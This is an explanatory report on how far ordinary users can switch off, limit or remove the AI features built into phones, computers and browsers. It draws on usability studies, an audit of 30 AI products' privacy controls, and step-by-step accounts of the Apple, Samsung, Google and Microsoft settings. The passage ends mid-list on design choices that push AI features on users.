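# Can ordinary users control the AI features built into their devices?

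## What does controlling an AI feature involve?

Phones, computers, browsers, televisions and speakers now come with artificial intelligence (AI) built in. A new phone may summarise messages, suggest replies, transcribe recordings or generate pictures, even though its owner never chose to install software for this. An embedded AI feature is an AI function that comes with the device, its operating system or a preinstalled app. Some embedded features only produce text or images. Others are AI agents, which take actions such as sending a message, buying something or deleting a file.

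Controlling an AI feature means deciding whether it runs, what data it can access and what it may do. The manufacturer decides part of this through the options it provides, and the rest depends on the owner. Most owners are ordinary users, meaning people who use a device daily but have no professional training in software or security.

### Where the feature sits in a phone

An AI feature on a Samsung Galaxy phone can involve an app, the operating system, an AI model and a company's server. The owner sees the apps, such as a photo gallery with an AI button or a keyboard that suggests replies. The phone's operating system, Google's Android, includes a background service named AICore, which manages an AI model called Gemini Nano. The model is a large file of trained numerical parameters that is stored on the phone and runs on the phone's own hardware. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a page for app developers,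 explains that an app passes a request to AICore, AICore runs the model, and the result goes back to the app. Developers can also set up the app to send the request automatically to a larger Google model in the cloud if Gemini Nano is unavailable on the phone.

The same button can send a task to a model on the device or to a server, and the owner may not be able to tell which. Google's help page *About Android AICore* says that personal data for tasks such as smart replies never goes to the cloud. That applies only to AICore, not to an app that uses a server when AICore can't do the task. iPhones have a similar division. According to Apple, a model on the phone selects priority notifications, while a description typed into Image Playground, the picture generator, goes to Apple's servers.

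The location matters because a switch in one place may have no effect in another. Deleting an app leaves the system service and the model in place. Disabling the service leaves the server running, and the owner cannot change how the server works from the phone, only stop requests from reaching it. AICore also downloads new versions of the model in the background, so a feature the owner examined in spring may run on a different model by autumn.

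### Six acts of control

"Control" covers several activities that need very different amounts of skill. The table lists six, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Act | What the user does | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Turns the feature off or declines it | To know that it exists and find the switch |
| Limit | Keeps it, but restricts its data or powers | To understand what each permission allows |
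| Supervise | Approves or denies an agent's actions as it works | Attention at every request, and enough context to judge it |
| Check | Finds out what it did and where data went | A record of its activity, and the ability to read it |
| Replace | Installs a different app, system or model | Compatible software, and the skill to install and maintain it |
| Rebuild | Changes the code and produces a working version | Programming skill, the source code, and a device that accepts the result |

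How hard it is to refuse an AI feature depends first on its default, the state a setting has if the user does nothing. If the feature runs by default, the user has to opt out to stop it. Users supervise an agent mostly through permission prompts, which ask them to allow or deny an action before it happens. They are watching for overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the agent received. A user who tires of answering prompts can set a standing rule, which tells the system to allow, ask about or never perform a class of actions. This limits the agent without requiring attention to each action, but the user has to anticipate what the agent might do.

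To check what their phone sent to Apple's servers, iPhone owners can turn on a report with a few taps in the privacy settings, then export a file of the requests. It is much harder to work out from the file whether anything went wrong.

Replacing a feature can be as simple as installing another keyboard, or it can mean changing the firmware, the software stored in a device that starts and runs its hardware. People also use "firmware" to mean the whole system image of a phone or router. Rebuilding a feature is easiest to imagine with open source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. The nearest counterpart for AI models is open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the training data and code are public.

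The ranking is only approximate. Swapping one keyboard app for another is easier than reading a log, and supervising an agent all day may be more tiring than either. A software maintainer, a consumer group or a regulator can also exercise control on users' behalf, which is called delegated control. For rebuilding a feature, this is the only kind of control most people could ever have.

### When is a control usable?

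Usable security is the research field that tests whether people can operate security and privacy tools correctly. One of its founding studies is by Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*. They proposed that security software is usable if the people who are expected to use it

1. reliably become aware of the security tasks they need to perform,
2. can figure out how to perform them,
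3. don't make dangerous errors, and
4. are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it.

The definition applies fairly well to AI features. An owner who has never heard of a feature fails the first condition, however simple the switch is. An owner who flips the wrong switch and believes the data now stays on the phone has made the kind of error the third condition covers.

Whitten and Tygar applied their test to PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. They picked it because its interface was good by consumer software standards, with labelled buttons and icons, and because it was marketed as cryptography for novices. PGP gives each person a pair of keys. Other people use the public key to lock a message, and only the private key opens it. To send a secret to five colleagues, the sender has to obtain the colleagues' public keys rather than use their own.

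The twelve participants were experienced email users with at least some college education, and a few were programmers. None could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography before the test. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted email. They had the manuals and could get hints by writing to the team members, whom the experimenter played from a laptop.

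Four of the twelve participants completed the task. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so the recipients couldn't read it, and just two of them corrected the mistake before time ran out. Three participants sent the secret unencrypted. Two noticed immediately, but the third seemed to think that the program had encrypted the message invisibly. He kept looking for a way to "turn on" encryption, and at one point believed he had done so by changing something in the preferences window.

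Twelve people are too few to estimate a percentage for the population, and public-key encryption requires a mental model that an off switch doesn't. But the difficulty wasn't limited to 1990s software. BuzzFeed News reported that nine pairs of participants failed in a later test of a newer PGP program, and only one of those pairs got as far as exchanging keys. The 1999 test was also easier than real life in some respects, because participants knew from the task description that they had to encrypt, and they had an hour and a half with nothing else to do.

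Phone owners seldom have either advantage. Whitten and Tygar describe the "unmotivated user" property: security is usually a secondary goal, because people sit down to send email or browse the web and hope that they are protected. They add that a secret exposed even briefly may already have reached someone else, so fixing the mistake afterwards doesn't undo it. Both points apply to an AI feature that reads messages. Its owner picked up the phone to answer a friend, and turning the feature off later won't retrieve what it has already sent to a server.

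### What adults can do with a computer

The largest source of evidence on this is the Survey of Adult Skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly high-income countries, conducts it about once a decade. The first cycle ran from 2011 to 2018 and covered 245,000 adults in 39 countries and economies. It included a test of "problem solving in technology-rich environments", in which people did practical tasks on a computer.

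The OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* reports that, on average across the participating OECD countries, 43% of adults scored at Level 1 or below on the problem-solving test. People at Level 1 can complete a task only if someone states the goal explicitly and everything happens in a single, familiar environment. The OECD's *Skills Matter*, the final report on that survey cycle, gives sorting emails into existing folders as an example. Another 26% of adults did not take the test, 16% because they could not use a computer and 10% because they were unwilling to. The remaining 31% or so scored above Level 1. More than 40% of people aged 25 to 34 reached these higher levels, compared with about 10% of those aged 55 to 65.

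The latest round, from 2022 and 2023, covered 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, but it no longer includes this test. The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* explains that the test was replaced because it mixed up two abilities, solving problems and handling computers, and because in some countries as many as 57% of people dropped out of it for lack of familiarity with the equipment. Its replacement, "adaptive problem solving", measures how people reach a goal when circumstances change along the way, for instance when an obstacle appears on a planned driving route. Only 26 of its 65 tasks have a digital setting. The OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills to other international adult skills surveys* says that the new scores are not comparable with the old ones and that the new test does not systematically measure skill with digital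 environments. Since this survey is the only internationally comparable assessment of adults' skills, there is no up-to-date international score for that skill, which is the one that matters most to someone facing an unfamiliar settings menu.

The new round does measure skills relevant to reading the menu. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults in OECD countries had low literacy or numeracy in 2023, and that adults at that level typically struggle to understand simple instructions or fill out basic forms. The OECD's *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive* reports that 18% lacked even the most basic proficiency in any of the three domains (literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving).

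The most recent large figures on digital skills are European. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that about 93% of the EU's population went online every week in 2025, but 40% lacked basic digital skills. Even in the Netherlands, which did best, 16% lacked them. To count as having basic skills, a person needs only to be able to do one activity in each of five areas, such as communication, safety and problem solving. Cedefop's *Adults (16-74 year-olds) with at least basic digital skills (%)* notes that the indicator infers skill from what people have done online or with software, so it is not a direct test.

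None of these surveys had people try to switch off an AI feature, so they don't measure what share of people could. But they do make it hard to defend the assumption that everyone who uses a device every day can also configure it.

### Meaningful and nominal control

Control over an AI feature is meaningful if a person can use it with the skill and time they have, and if doing so changes what the device does. Control is nominal if few people can use it, or if the setting works as designed but changes little.

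A small experiment with the Galaxy phone shows the second kind of failure. In Android Authority's *I disabled the AICore app on my Samsung phone*, the reporter Andy Walker searched for AICore in the list of apps, stopped it and disabled it, which takes a minute for someone who knows the app's name. In a separate menu, he turned on a setting that restricts Samsung's AI features to processing on the device. Two image-editing functions in the gallery then had no local model to use, and they displayed a prompt to turn off the restriction so they could run in the cloud. Live Transcribe and Circle to Search, a visual search tool, worked as before.

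Whether Walker gained meaningful control depends on the aim. Disabling AICore works for an owner who wants to stop the local model from running, but only partly for one who wants no AI on the phone. It can also reduce privacy, because without the second setting, tasks that the phone used to handle itself may go to a server. This was one reporter with one phone, and other models may behave differently. But the pattern follows from the layers described above, and an owner who doesn't know about them has no reason to expect it.

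How the obstacles add up is a matter of simple arithmetic. Start with everyone who would want a certain feature off if they knew about it. Some of them know that it exists. Some of those find the control, some of those complete the steps, and for some of those the effect lasts. The share who end up with what they wanted is

share who succeed = know × find × complete × lasts

where each factor counts only the people who got through the step before. Suppose the four shares are 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. These numbers are invented, purely to show the method. The product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.2688, or about 27%. Out of 1,000 people who would want the feature off, 800 know of it, 480 find the switch, 384 complete the steps and 269 still have it off later on.

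In this example, no step stops more than 40% of the people who reach it, yet almost three quarters fail overall. The overall success rate can't exceed the lowest share, so the worst step is usually the one to fix. If designers raised the second share from 0.6 to 0.9 by moving the switch to an obvious place, the success rate would rise to about 40%. Making the choice permanent instead would raise it to about 38%.

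Counting completed opt-outs would also fail to identify the people affected by the last factor. In the example, 115 people turned the feature off correctly but have it running again, for example because an update or another app turned it back on. Some of them will notice. The others will wrongly believe it is off, like the man who thought he had turned on encryption in the preferences window.

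## What can users switch off, and does it stay off?

Most of the big AI products have some kind of off switch, but it often covers less than an owner would expect, and a later update can undo it. The broadest evidence on which controls exist comes from *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026). The researchers read the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies, including Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and listed every setting or action that stops or limits something the product does.

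### An audit of 30 AI products

The researchers selected the ten largest technology companies and the ten most valuable AI companies in 2026 rankings, then added xAI and DeepSeek because their chatbots are among the most used. Four of the 22 had no AI assistant or agent that the public could use. In October 2026, the researchers gathered privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation from the other 18. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, searched for relevant pages, and a second AI agent rechecked each one. The researchers then reviewed all the pages themselves and added others where the documentation looked incomplete.

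They ended up with 788 settings and actions, but far fewer than 788 off switches. For example, 73 of them delete data that a company already has, and 34 are ways to submit a request under a privacy law. The sample also includes platforms for software developers, whose controls an ordinary user will never see. These are the counts that matter most to someone who wants less AI, or wants to share less with it:

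| Control | Products that document it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Turn an AI feature or assistant on or off | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Stop the company keeping what the user submits | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Stop wake words and always-on listening | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| Stop proactive suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 | 33% |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 | 24% |
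| Opt out of human review of the user's data | 6 of 30 | 20% |

The totals differ because some controls don't apply to every product. A standalone chatbot, for instance, has no AI feature to turn off, since the AI is the whole product.

Users can usually turn a feature off or delete their data. It is much harder to keep an assistant but stop it from listening for its name, making suggestions or working in the background. Only a third of the relevant products document a way to stop suggestions and background activity.

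Even the 82% for on/off switches overstates users' control, because a product with a switch for a single feature counts as much as one with a switch for everything. The 18 products had 67 on/off controls between them, nearly four each. A large number of controls can mean that the company has split one decision into many. The audit found 32 controls for Apple Intelligence and Siri just after Apple had removed the one that turned off all of Apple Intelligence.

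The sample is also small. The researchers' statistical method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 53% for 8 of 24 products. The researchers also chose the biggest companies, so the results may not apply to a television or speaker from a smaller brand.

Only 40% of the 788 settings and actions have a documented default, so for most of them, someone who reads the documentation won't know whether the feature is already running. The share with a documented default falls to 19% for opt-outs that require a request to the company.

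The main limitation is that the researchers recorded what companies document and didn't test whether the controls work. Testing would require other methods, such as watching a device's network traffic. They also viewed the documentation while in the United States and may have missed controls that are offered only in other countries or that appear only after a user logs in.

### What "off" can mean

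Turning off an AI feature can have four different effects:

1. The button disappears.
2. The processing stops.
3. The company stops collecting data.
4. The model is gone from the device.

Which of these is important depends on why the owner wants the feature off. Someone annoyed by a button needs only the first. A doctor with confidential messages on their phone cares about the second and third, and a person whose laptop is nearly full cares about the fourth.

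Opting out can stop one part of what an AI feature does while the rest continues. Kochar and colleagues demonstrated this with small working prototypes of AI assistants. In one, a user runs eight web searches on subjects such as the side effects of metformin and signs of anxiety, and a classifier uses them to infer facts about the user's health, money and housing. If the user opts out, the software still makes the inferences but no longer saves them to a profile. The search results are the same either way, so the user can't see the difference.

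In another prototype, an agent researches a phone across eight publishers' websites. When the user opts out of logging, the publishers that respect the choice stop recording the visits. But the AI provider, which relays the requests, still logs which publishers the agent contacted and what it asked.

### Turning off Apple Intelligence on an iPhone

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its devices, such as message summaries, writing help and image generation. For its first two years, users could turn them all off with one switch. Popular Science's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence on all your Apple devices* describes how this worked in early 2025, when Apple began turning the features on by default. Owners could open Settings, choose "Apple Intelligence & Siri" and turn off the switch at the top, which hid all the features and removed the models from the device. The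 update that turned the features on by default left them off for people who had already refused them.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026) still gave much the same instructions on 28 August 2026. On 14 September, Apple released iOS 27, which doesn't have the switch. Apple says its new generation of AI features is "automatically available" on eligible devices after the update.

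Siri AI, a new version of the voice assistant that works more like a chatbot, is a partial exception. According to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, published before the release, the phone asks the owner after the update whether to enable it. iPhone owners in the European Union aren't asked, because Apple isn't offering Siri AI on iPhones there (Apple, 2026). They do get the other new features, such as photo editing and image generation.

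iPhone owners who don't want the AI features in iOS 27 have to switch them off one at a time. *Siri Classic brings old things back to life* (Fleishman, 2026) lists most of the switches. *Як вимкнути або обмежити Apple Intelligence на iPhone* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of another guide, adds a few more. The table below counts each menu the owner opens and each setting they change, but not scrolling or going back.

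| Place in Settings | What to change | Settings | Taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen Time > Content & Privacy Restrictions | Turn the restrictions on. Then, under Siri, choose Siri Classic and disallow Writing Assistance, Image Creation, Realistic Images, Math Assistance and Extensions | 7 | 17 |
| Apps > Messages | Summarize Messages | 1 | 3 |
| Apps > Mail | Summarize Message Previews, Personalize Smart Replies | 2 | 3 |
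| Apps > Phone | Suggestions in Voicemail, Show When Calling | 2 | 3 |
| Apps > Journal | Get Writing Prompts | 1 | 2 |
| Notifications | Summarize Notifications, Prioritize Notifications | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **33** |

The old switch took three taps by the same count. The new total is an estimate based on two taps for every item in the Screen Time menu, the number that Writing Assistance takes.

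Someone who has the list can make the 33 taps in a few minutes. Without it, the owner has to find 15 settings in six places. The largest group is in Screen Time, a menu better known for limiting how long children use their phones. Fleishman notes that these settings don't appear in the Siri menu, where an owner would probably look first. They also have no effect until the owner turns on restrictions as a whole, which are off by default.

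The wording can confuse experts too. The security analyst Dormann (2026) switched from Siri AI to Siri Classic and saw that none of the settings below it changed. He couldn't tell whether Siri Classic with those features allowed contained less AI than Siri AI with all of them disallowed. He also didn't know whether the phone had more AI settings elsewhere, which it did.

Apple Intelligence works only if the device and Siri are set to the same supported language. Fleishman reports that some users therefore disable it by setting Siri to a language that Apple Intelligence doesn't support, though this causes some inconvenience. Turning off Siri altogether is more obvious but may not be enough. In *Mandatory Apple Intelligence*, the software developer Tsai (2026) first thought that this would also turn off Apple Intelligence, but later doubted it.

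### What remains on Apple devices

Even after all 33 taps, parts of Apple Intelligence remain. Apple lists about 40 features, and the two guides describe switches for only some of them. Neither guide mentions a switch for live translation, for example, or for searching photos by description. These features mostly run when the owner asks for them. They will still bother someone who wants no AI on the phone, though perhaps not someone who worries about unprompted summaries.

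Some owners would be happy with AI that runs on their own device and object only to sending data to a server. Apple has no setting that allows only on-device features, as one of its product managers confirmed when an administrator asked on the company's developer forum. Organisations can turn off features that may use a server, but only one at a time. Samsung does have a setting that restricts AI to the device, and Walker used it in the AICore experiment.

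The models can also stay behind. Zorz (2026), in *RemoveMacAI turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27 and deletes its models*, reports that about 12 GB of models remain on a Mac after its owner disables the features. An independent developer has released a free tool, RemoveMacAI, that deletes them. The owner has to

1. run a command in a text window,
2. confirm the list of changes, and
3. approve a configuration profile, a settings file of the kind that organisations use to manage many computers.

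The profile turns the features off and redirects future model downloads to an address on the Mac that doesn't respond, so macOS can't download the models again. Another command reverses these changes.

The tool does what the old switch did, but using it takes more skill and trust. Anyone can read its code before running it, but most people wouldn't understand it. As a side effect, the tool disables features in other companies' apps that rely on Apple's models, and it stops the Mac's calendar from creating events from typed descriptions. Dictation still works because it uses separate models.

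Apple's data defaults are mixed. Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that owners have to opt in before Apple uses their data to improve its models. But *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*, another pre-release guide, from Tom's Guide, says that Siri conversations are kept "Forever" by default, though owners can change this to 30 days or one year.

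Whether switching off a feature deletes its old records can also depend on a second, unrelated feature. Before iOS 27, Apple promised in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* to delete the transcripts stored on the device if the owner turned off both Siri and Dictation. People who turned off Siri but still dictated their text messages had to delete the transcripts separately in the Siri settings.

### Windows, Android and browsers

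On a Windows 11 computer, "Copilot" is both an app and a set of buttons in other apps. *How to remove AI from your life*, Morgan's October 2026 guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, gives the steps for each. Removing the app takes about six clicks. The user opens Settings, then Apps, then Installed apps, clicks the three dots next to Microsoft Copilot, chooses Uninstall and confirms.

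This doesn't affect the Copilot buttons in Microsoft's office programs. To remove those, the owner of a personal account has to open Word, go to File, Options and Copilot, untick a box, click OK and restart the program. They have to do the same in Excel and PowerPoint, then repeat the process on any other computer they use. That is 15 clicks per computer, not counting the restarts or Outlook, which has its own setting. People with a work or school account might not see the option, because their organisation controls it.

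An adviser at Which? told Morgan that members ask how to remove Copilot from the office programs far more often than they ask about removing any other AI feature. Those members pay for technical support, so they aren't typical of all users. But some people evidently want the feature gone and haven't found out how to remove it themselves.

Recall is a separate Windows feature for newer computers that can run AI models on their own hardware. It saves snapshots of the screen so that users can later search for something they saw. When Microsoft announced Recall in 2024, it planned to turn the feature on by default, but changed this after security researchers objected. Recall now stays off unless the owner accepts it while setting up the computer. Morgan warns that it's easy to agree without realising what the feature does.

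Someone who did agree can open Settings, then "Privacy & security", then "Recall & snapshots", and switch off "Save snapshots". This stops new snapshots but leaves the existing ones, which are a searchable record of the person's past activity on the computer. Deleting them is a separate step in the same menu.

On Android phones, Google's Gemini assistant is an app. According to the digital rights group EFF, an owner can remove it by holding down its icon and choosing to delete it. Deleting the app leaves AICore and the Gemini Nano model on the phone.

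Samsung adds its own AI features to Android. Kochar and colleagues found 39 documented controls for Galaxy AI and Samsung's assistant, Bixby, more than they found for Apple Intelligence and Siri. These controls can interact, as they did in Walker's experiment.

Microsoft is testing a switch in Edge that disables AI features running on the device. Vivek (2026) notes in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI* that it isn't clear exactly what the switch turns off. In February 2026, Mozilla announced a single Firefox setting that blocks the browser's AI enhancements, including future ones, and promised that the user's choice would survive updates.

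Most of these controls achieve one or two of the four effects and leave something behind:

| What the owner does | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off Apple Intelligence (iOS 26) | All its features, and the phone deletes the models | A setting that lets Siri learn from each app |
| Turns off AI features one by one (macOS 27) | Those features | About 12 GB of models |
| Disables AICore (Galaxy phone) | The local model | Buttons that offer to use the cloud |
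| Uninstalls Copilot (Windows 11) | The Copilot app | Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook |
| Turns off "Save snapshots" (Recall) | New snapshots | Old snapshots, until the owner deletes them |
| Deletes the Gemini app (Android) | The assistant | AICore and the Gemini Nano model |

The first row shows that a master switch may not turn everything off. In *Do I have to turn off "Learn from this App" on every single app*, a question on Apple's user forum, Andvari (2026) describes turning off Apple Intelligence on an iPhone with iOS 26 and finding "Learn from this App" still on for dozens of apps. The user who wrote the top-ranked reply couldn't find a setting to turn it off for all apps at once.

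### When an update reverses the choice

An update can turn AI features back on after a user has switched them off. Dormann warned in September 2026 that this would happen to people who had disabled Apple Intelligence when they installed iOS 27. This is one analyst's account, but it fits with Apple's description of the features as automatically available after the update. By contrast, Apple's update in early 2025 left the features off for people who had already refused them. Owners who concluded from that update that the setting was permanent would have had no reason to check it again.

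Updates can also add features that the owner has never had a chance to refuse. Someone who turned off message summaries last year might get a writing assistant this year. If each new feature is on by default, the owner has to keep looking for new switches. A lasting opt-out would need to cover future features, as the Firefox setting is meant to do.

Kochar and colleagues built a prototype to show that this is technically possible. A user signs up for an assistant and agrees to let it read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. The prototype keeps a record of the types of tool the user has agreed to and checks every action against it. The new tools aren't on the record, so they stay off until the user approves them. Without this check, the assistant could use both tools as soon as the update arrived.

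The prototype shows that an update can preserve a user's earlier choice without making the assistant less capable than before. It runs on the researchers' own software, though, so the same check may not be easy for a large company to add to an operating system.

### When the company removes the setting

Companies sometimes remove a control altogether. Some Echo speakers could process spoken requests themselves, and their owners could choose not to send voice recordings to Amazon's servers. Amazon removed that option in March 2025, telling affected customers that the new AI features of its assistant, Alexa, relied on the computing power of its cloud. Customers could still ask Amazon not to save their recordings, so of the four effects, they kept control over storage but lost control over where the processing happens.

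Apple's removal of its main switch is similar, but it affects the whole set of AI features. One possible reason is that Apple Intelligence is, according to the company's support page, "integrated deeply into the OS". If AI is part of search, the keyboard and the photo library, a single on/off switch may no longer make sense. Siri is already hard to separate from search. Klosowski (2026) explains in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that once an owner enables Siri AI, it shares an interface with Spotlight, the phone's built-in search, so pulling down on the screen to look for an app opens both.

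The Apple commentator John Gruber has made a version of this argument, comparing the demand for a system-wide switch to a demand for one that turns off Spotlight. Tsai, who quotes him, replied that users can turn off Spotlight and that this is a good thing.

Integration is not a very convincing reason for having no switch at all. Apple provided one through iOS 26, when its AI features were already spread across many apps. RemoveMacAI works largely by applying restrictions that Apple built into macOS, so the company already has the means to disable many of the features together. Apple would still have some new work to do, because the tool has to force certain settings for which Apple provides no restriction. With integrated features, a switch might also disable other functions that depend on the same models, but owners could decide whether to accept that if the switch came with a list of what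 would stop working.

Fleishman suggests that Apple has little commercial interest in making Siri easy to turn off, because it now mostly does what the company promised years ago. This is a guess about Apple's motives, but it would also explain why the remaining settings are so scattered.

People can keep a setting that an update removes by not installing the update. iPhones that stay on iOS 26 still have the main switch. Gruber reports that some institutions with rules against AI won't allow the new macOS until they can remove Apple Intelligence from it, which also means not buying new Macs that run only that version. Individuals who skip an update also miss all its improvements.

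### When data outlasts the opt-out

An opt-out normally applies to future data, not to data the company already holds. Even modes that promise to leave no trace keep conversations after the user closes the window. Kochar and colleagues found that Perplexity keeps "incognito" conversations for 24 hours, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days.

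Companies also keep some data for security or legal reasons. Google keeps everything that passes through the version of Gemini it offers to software developers for 55 days to detect violations of its rules. OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days but may keep them longer if legally required to. These purposes are reasonable, and some protect users, but they mean that someone who has found the right setting and used it correctly still can't be sure when the data will be gone.

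Users sometimes share data without noticing, even after switching a setting off. A user can turn off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting, but if they later send Google feedback about an answer, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats and may use them to improve Gemini.

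## Can people find and use the switches?

A switch only helps people who can find it and work out what it does. Researchers have tested this by asking people to turn something off on a phone or website and watching them try. The experiments described here mostly covered older features, such as location services and targeted ads. Siri, before Apple Intelligence, was the closest they came to an embedded AI feature. The results are still relevant because companies put the switches for newer features in the same kinds of menu.

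### Watching people try to opt out

In an early experiment, reported in *Why Johnny Can't Opt Out*, Leon and colleagues (2012) observed 45 people as they set up and used nine tools for limiting behavioural advertising, in which companies track what people do online to choose their ads. Some tools blocked requests to advertising companies, some stored a file in the browser to signal that the user had opted out, and others were settings in the browser itself. All nine had serious usability flaws. Participants didn't recognise most of the advertising companies they were supposed to choose between, and they often thought a tool was blocking behavioural advertising when they hadn't set it up to do so.

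In *It's a scavenger hunt*, Habib, Pearman and colleagues (2020) asked 24 people to use the privacy choices on nine real websites. Each person got two of three kinds of task: stopping marketing emails, stopping targeted ads, or having the company delete their data. They could search the web for help. Anyone who got stuck, or hadn't finished after eight minutes, received a hint to log in or to look for a page about privacy.

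Almost all the participants needed help to find a choice in the account settings or the privacy policy. The researchers use "almost all" for anything above 75% and don't give exact success rates. But they did count every click, scroll and ticked box, and compared the totals with the shortest possible route. These are the averages:

| Where the website put the choice | Shortest route | What participants did | Ratio |
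|---|---|---|---|
| Account settings | 9 actions | 26.1 actions | 2.9 |
| Link in the privacy policy | 22.3 actions | 37.5 actions | 1.7 |
| Written instructions in the privacy policy | 9.3 actions | 57.6 actions | 6.2 |

In theory, following written instructions takes about as much effort as changing an account setting, but in practice it took more than twice as many actions because the instructions were vague and people had to work out what to do. The 33 taps needed to turn off the AI features in iOS 27 are also the shortest route, so someone without a list of the settings will probably need many more.

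Ramokapane, Mazeli and Rashid ran a similar test on phones in the summer of 2017, reported in *Skip, Skip, Skip, Accept!!!* (2019). They gave 27 people phones with the original settings, either iPhone or Android depending on which each person normally used. The participants had to turn off location services, stop an app from using a feature such as location, limit ad tracking, and stop the phone from sending usage data to Apple or Google.

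Most participants in the study knew how to turn off location, and many then assumed the other tasks would be just as easy. They became less confident when they had to change features they had hardly heard of. Some participants who considered themselves experts failed, and three people gave up while looking for a setting. The study was mainly qualitative, so it reports few other counts.

The worst results came from a study of the apps and functions built into Apple devices. In *Privacy of Default Apps in Apple's Mobile Ecosystem*, Bourdoucen and Lindqvist (2024) first mapped the privacy settings. They found more than nine for Siri and more than 12 for the Safari browser, and Apple's official documents described only some of them. They then interviewed 15 Apple users by video call and asked them to disable features on an iPhone and a MacBook. Participants could look up anything and move on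 whenever they wanted.

None of them knew how to stop Siri, Safari, FaceTime or three other default apps from sharing data. They generally gave up after one or two attempts, without knowing whether they had succeeded.

This result is partly due to a demanding definition of success. Stopping an app from sharing any data is harder than turning it off, and even the researchers couldn't establish how many steps it takes. Someone who only wanted Siri to stop responding to its name could have done that with one switch. But when the researchers repeated their mapping in late 2022, two years and two major software versions later, they found little had changed.

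The participants in these studies were probably better at finding and using settings than the average device owner. All 24 people in the website study had cleared their cookies or browsing history before, and six had studied or worked in computing. Ramokapane and colleagues selected people who rated themselves reasonably good at configuring phones. Thirteen of the 15 Apple users were under 40.

The experimenters also told everyone what to turn off. This sets the share who know about the feature to 1 in the first section's formula, so the tests measure only the later steps. But people may try harder at home, with their own data at stake, than they do for a gift card in a laboratory.

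### Where people go wrong

Five causes account for most of the failures, and one person can run into several of them.

Some people don't know that a feature exists, which interviews can reveal but a test that names the feature can't. Ramokapane and colleagues classified 10 of their 27 participants as unaware of the default features on their phones. Even a participant with a background in computer science had never thought about the ad tracker. Location services were much better known, because apps repeatedly request permission to use them. Users get no such reminder about an AI feature that runs without requesting permission.

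Others look in the wrong menu. Apple users usually started with the main settings and then tried one menu after another until something looked relevant. In the 2017 phone study, people often searched for privacy settings under "security", and one tried the storage menu because its icon was attractive. It's hard to guess correctly when a company spreads the settings across several menus. Bourdoucen and Lindqvist found controls for Siri in its own menu, under iCloud and under Screen Time. Screen Time also has the largest group of AI switches in iOS 27.

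People who reach the right area can still misread a label. On a cryptocurrency website, a few participants who wanted to stop targeted ads clicked "advertisers", which led to a page for companies wanting to buy ads. Most of those who read the site's privacy policy followed a link to a Google tool that blocks tracking for website statistics but doesn't affect advertising. On a gaming website, an item about removing personal data looked like a button but was ordinary text, so nothing happened when people clicked it.

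When a feature has several switches, people often stop before they have used them all. Many Apple users thought they had disabled Siri completely by turning off "Hey Siri", the setting that makes the device listen for its name. The University of Colorado's privacy policy linked to three tools for opting out of targeted ads, and everyone who was asked to opt out there used only one or two of them. Some had sensible reasons, such as choosing the tools that covered the most companies, but they had very little information on which to base that choice.

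The last cause is that users mistakenly think they have finished. One of the websites required users to press "save" after changing a setting and didn't warn them if they forgot. A few participants found the right setting, changed it and left without saving. Others thought that opting out of ads in Chrome on a computer would also opt them out in Chrome on their phone.

Phones can also give users the false impression that a feature is off. In the versions Bourdoucen and Lindqvist examined, someone who postponed setting up Siri on a new device later saw it listed as off, even though it was still learning from apps to make suggestions. Ten of the 27 people in the 2017 study thought of settings as something to configure once, but around that time an iPhone update turned iCloud storage back on for users who had disabled it.

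Some participants made the opposite mistake and doubted a control that worked. On a science news website, people found the button for deleting their account but weren't sure it would also delete their data, so they looked for something else. The explanation appeared only after they clicked the button. One participant compared privacy controls to an elevator's door-close button, which is "just there to make you feel like you have some power". A clear confirmation message would help with both mistakes, as long as it listed anything that was still running.

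None of the studies counts how many failures each cause produced, but Habib and colleagues report that people struggled most with finding and recognising the right page. Most of those who used the account settings on two of the websites found them easy once they got there. So for a feature with a single switch, moving the switch to an obvious place may help more than rewording it. Siri's settings were in several menus, so moving one switch wouldn't be enough.

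### How the design of AI features adds to the difficulty

These experiments studied settings that were hard to find. Companies have also made AI features hard to avoid by redesigning the rest of the interface. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, documented this in software that existed before generative AI. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 programs and apps, including products from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. Some came from software they used themselves, and others from friends, colleagues and social media. They grouped the examples by strategy and compared them with a published classification of deceptive patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make.

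Many of the examples involve putting AI in the user's way:

- In the note-taking app Notion, pressing the space bar could open the AI assistant. Other commands required a slash, which people are much less likely to type by accident.
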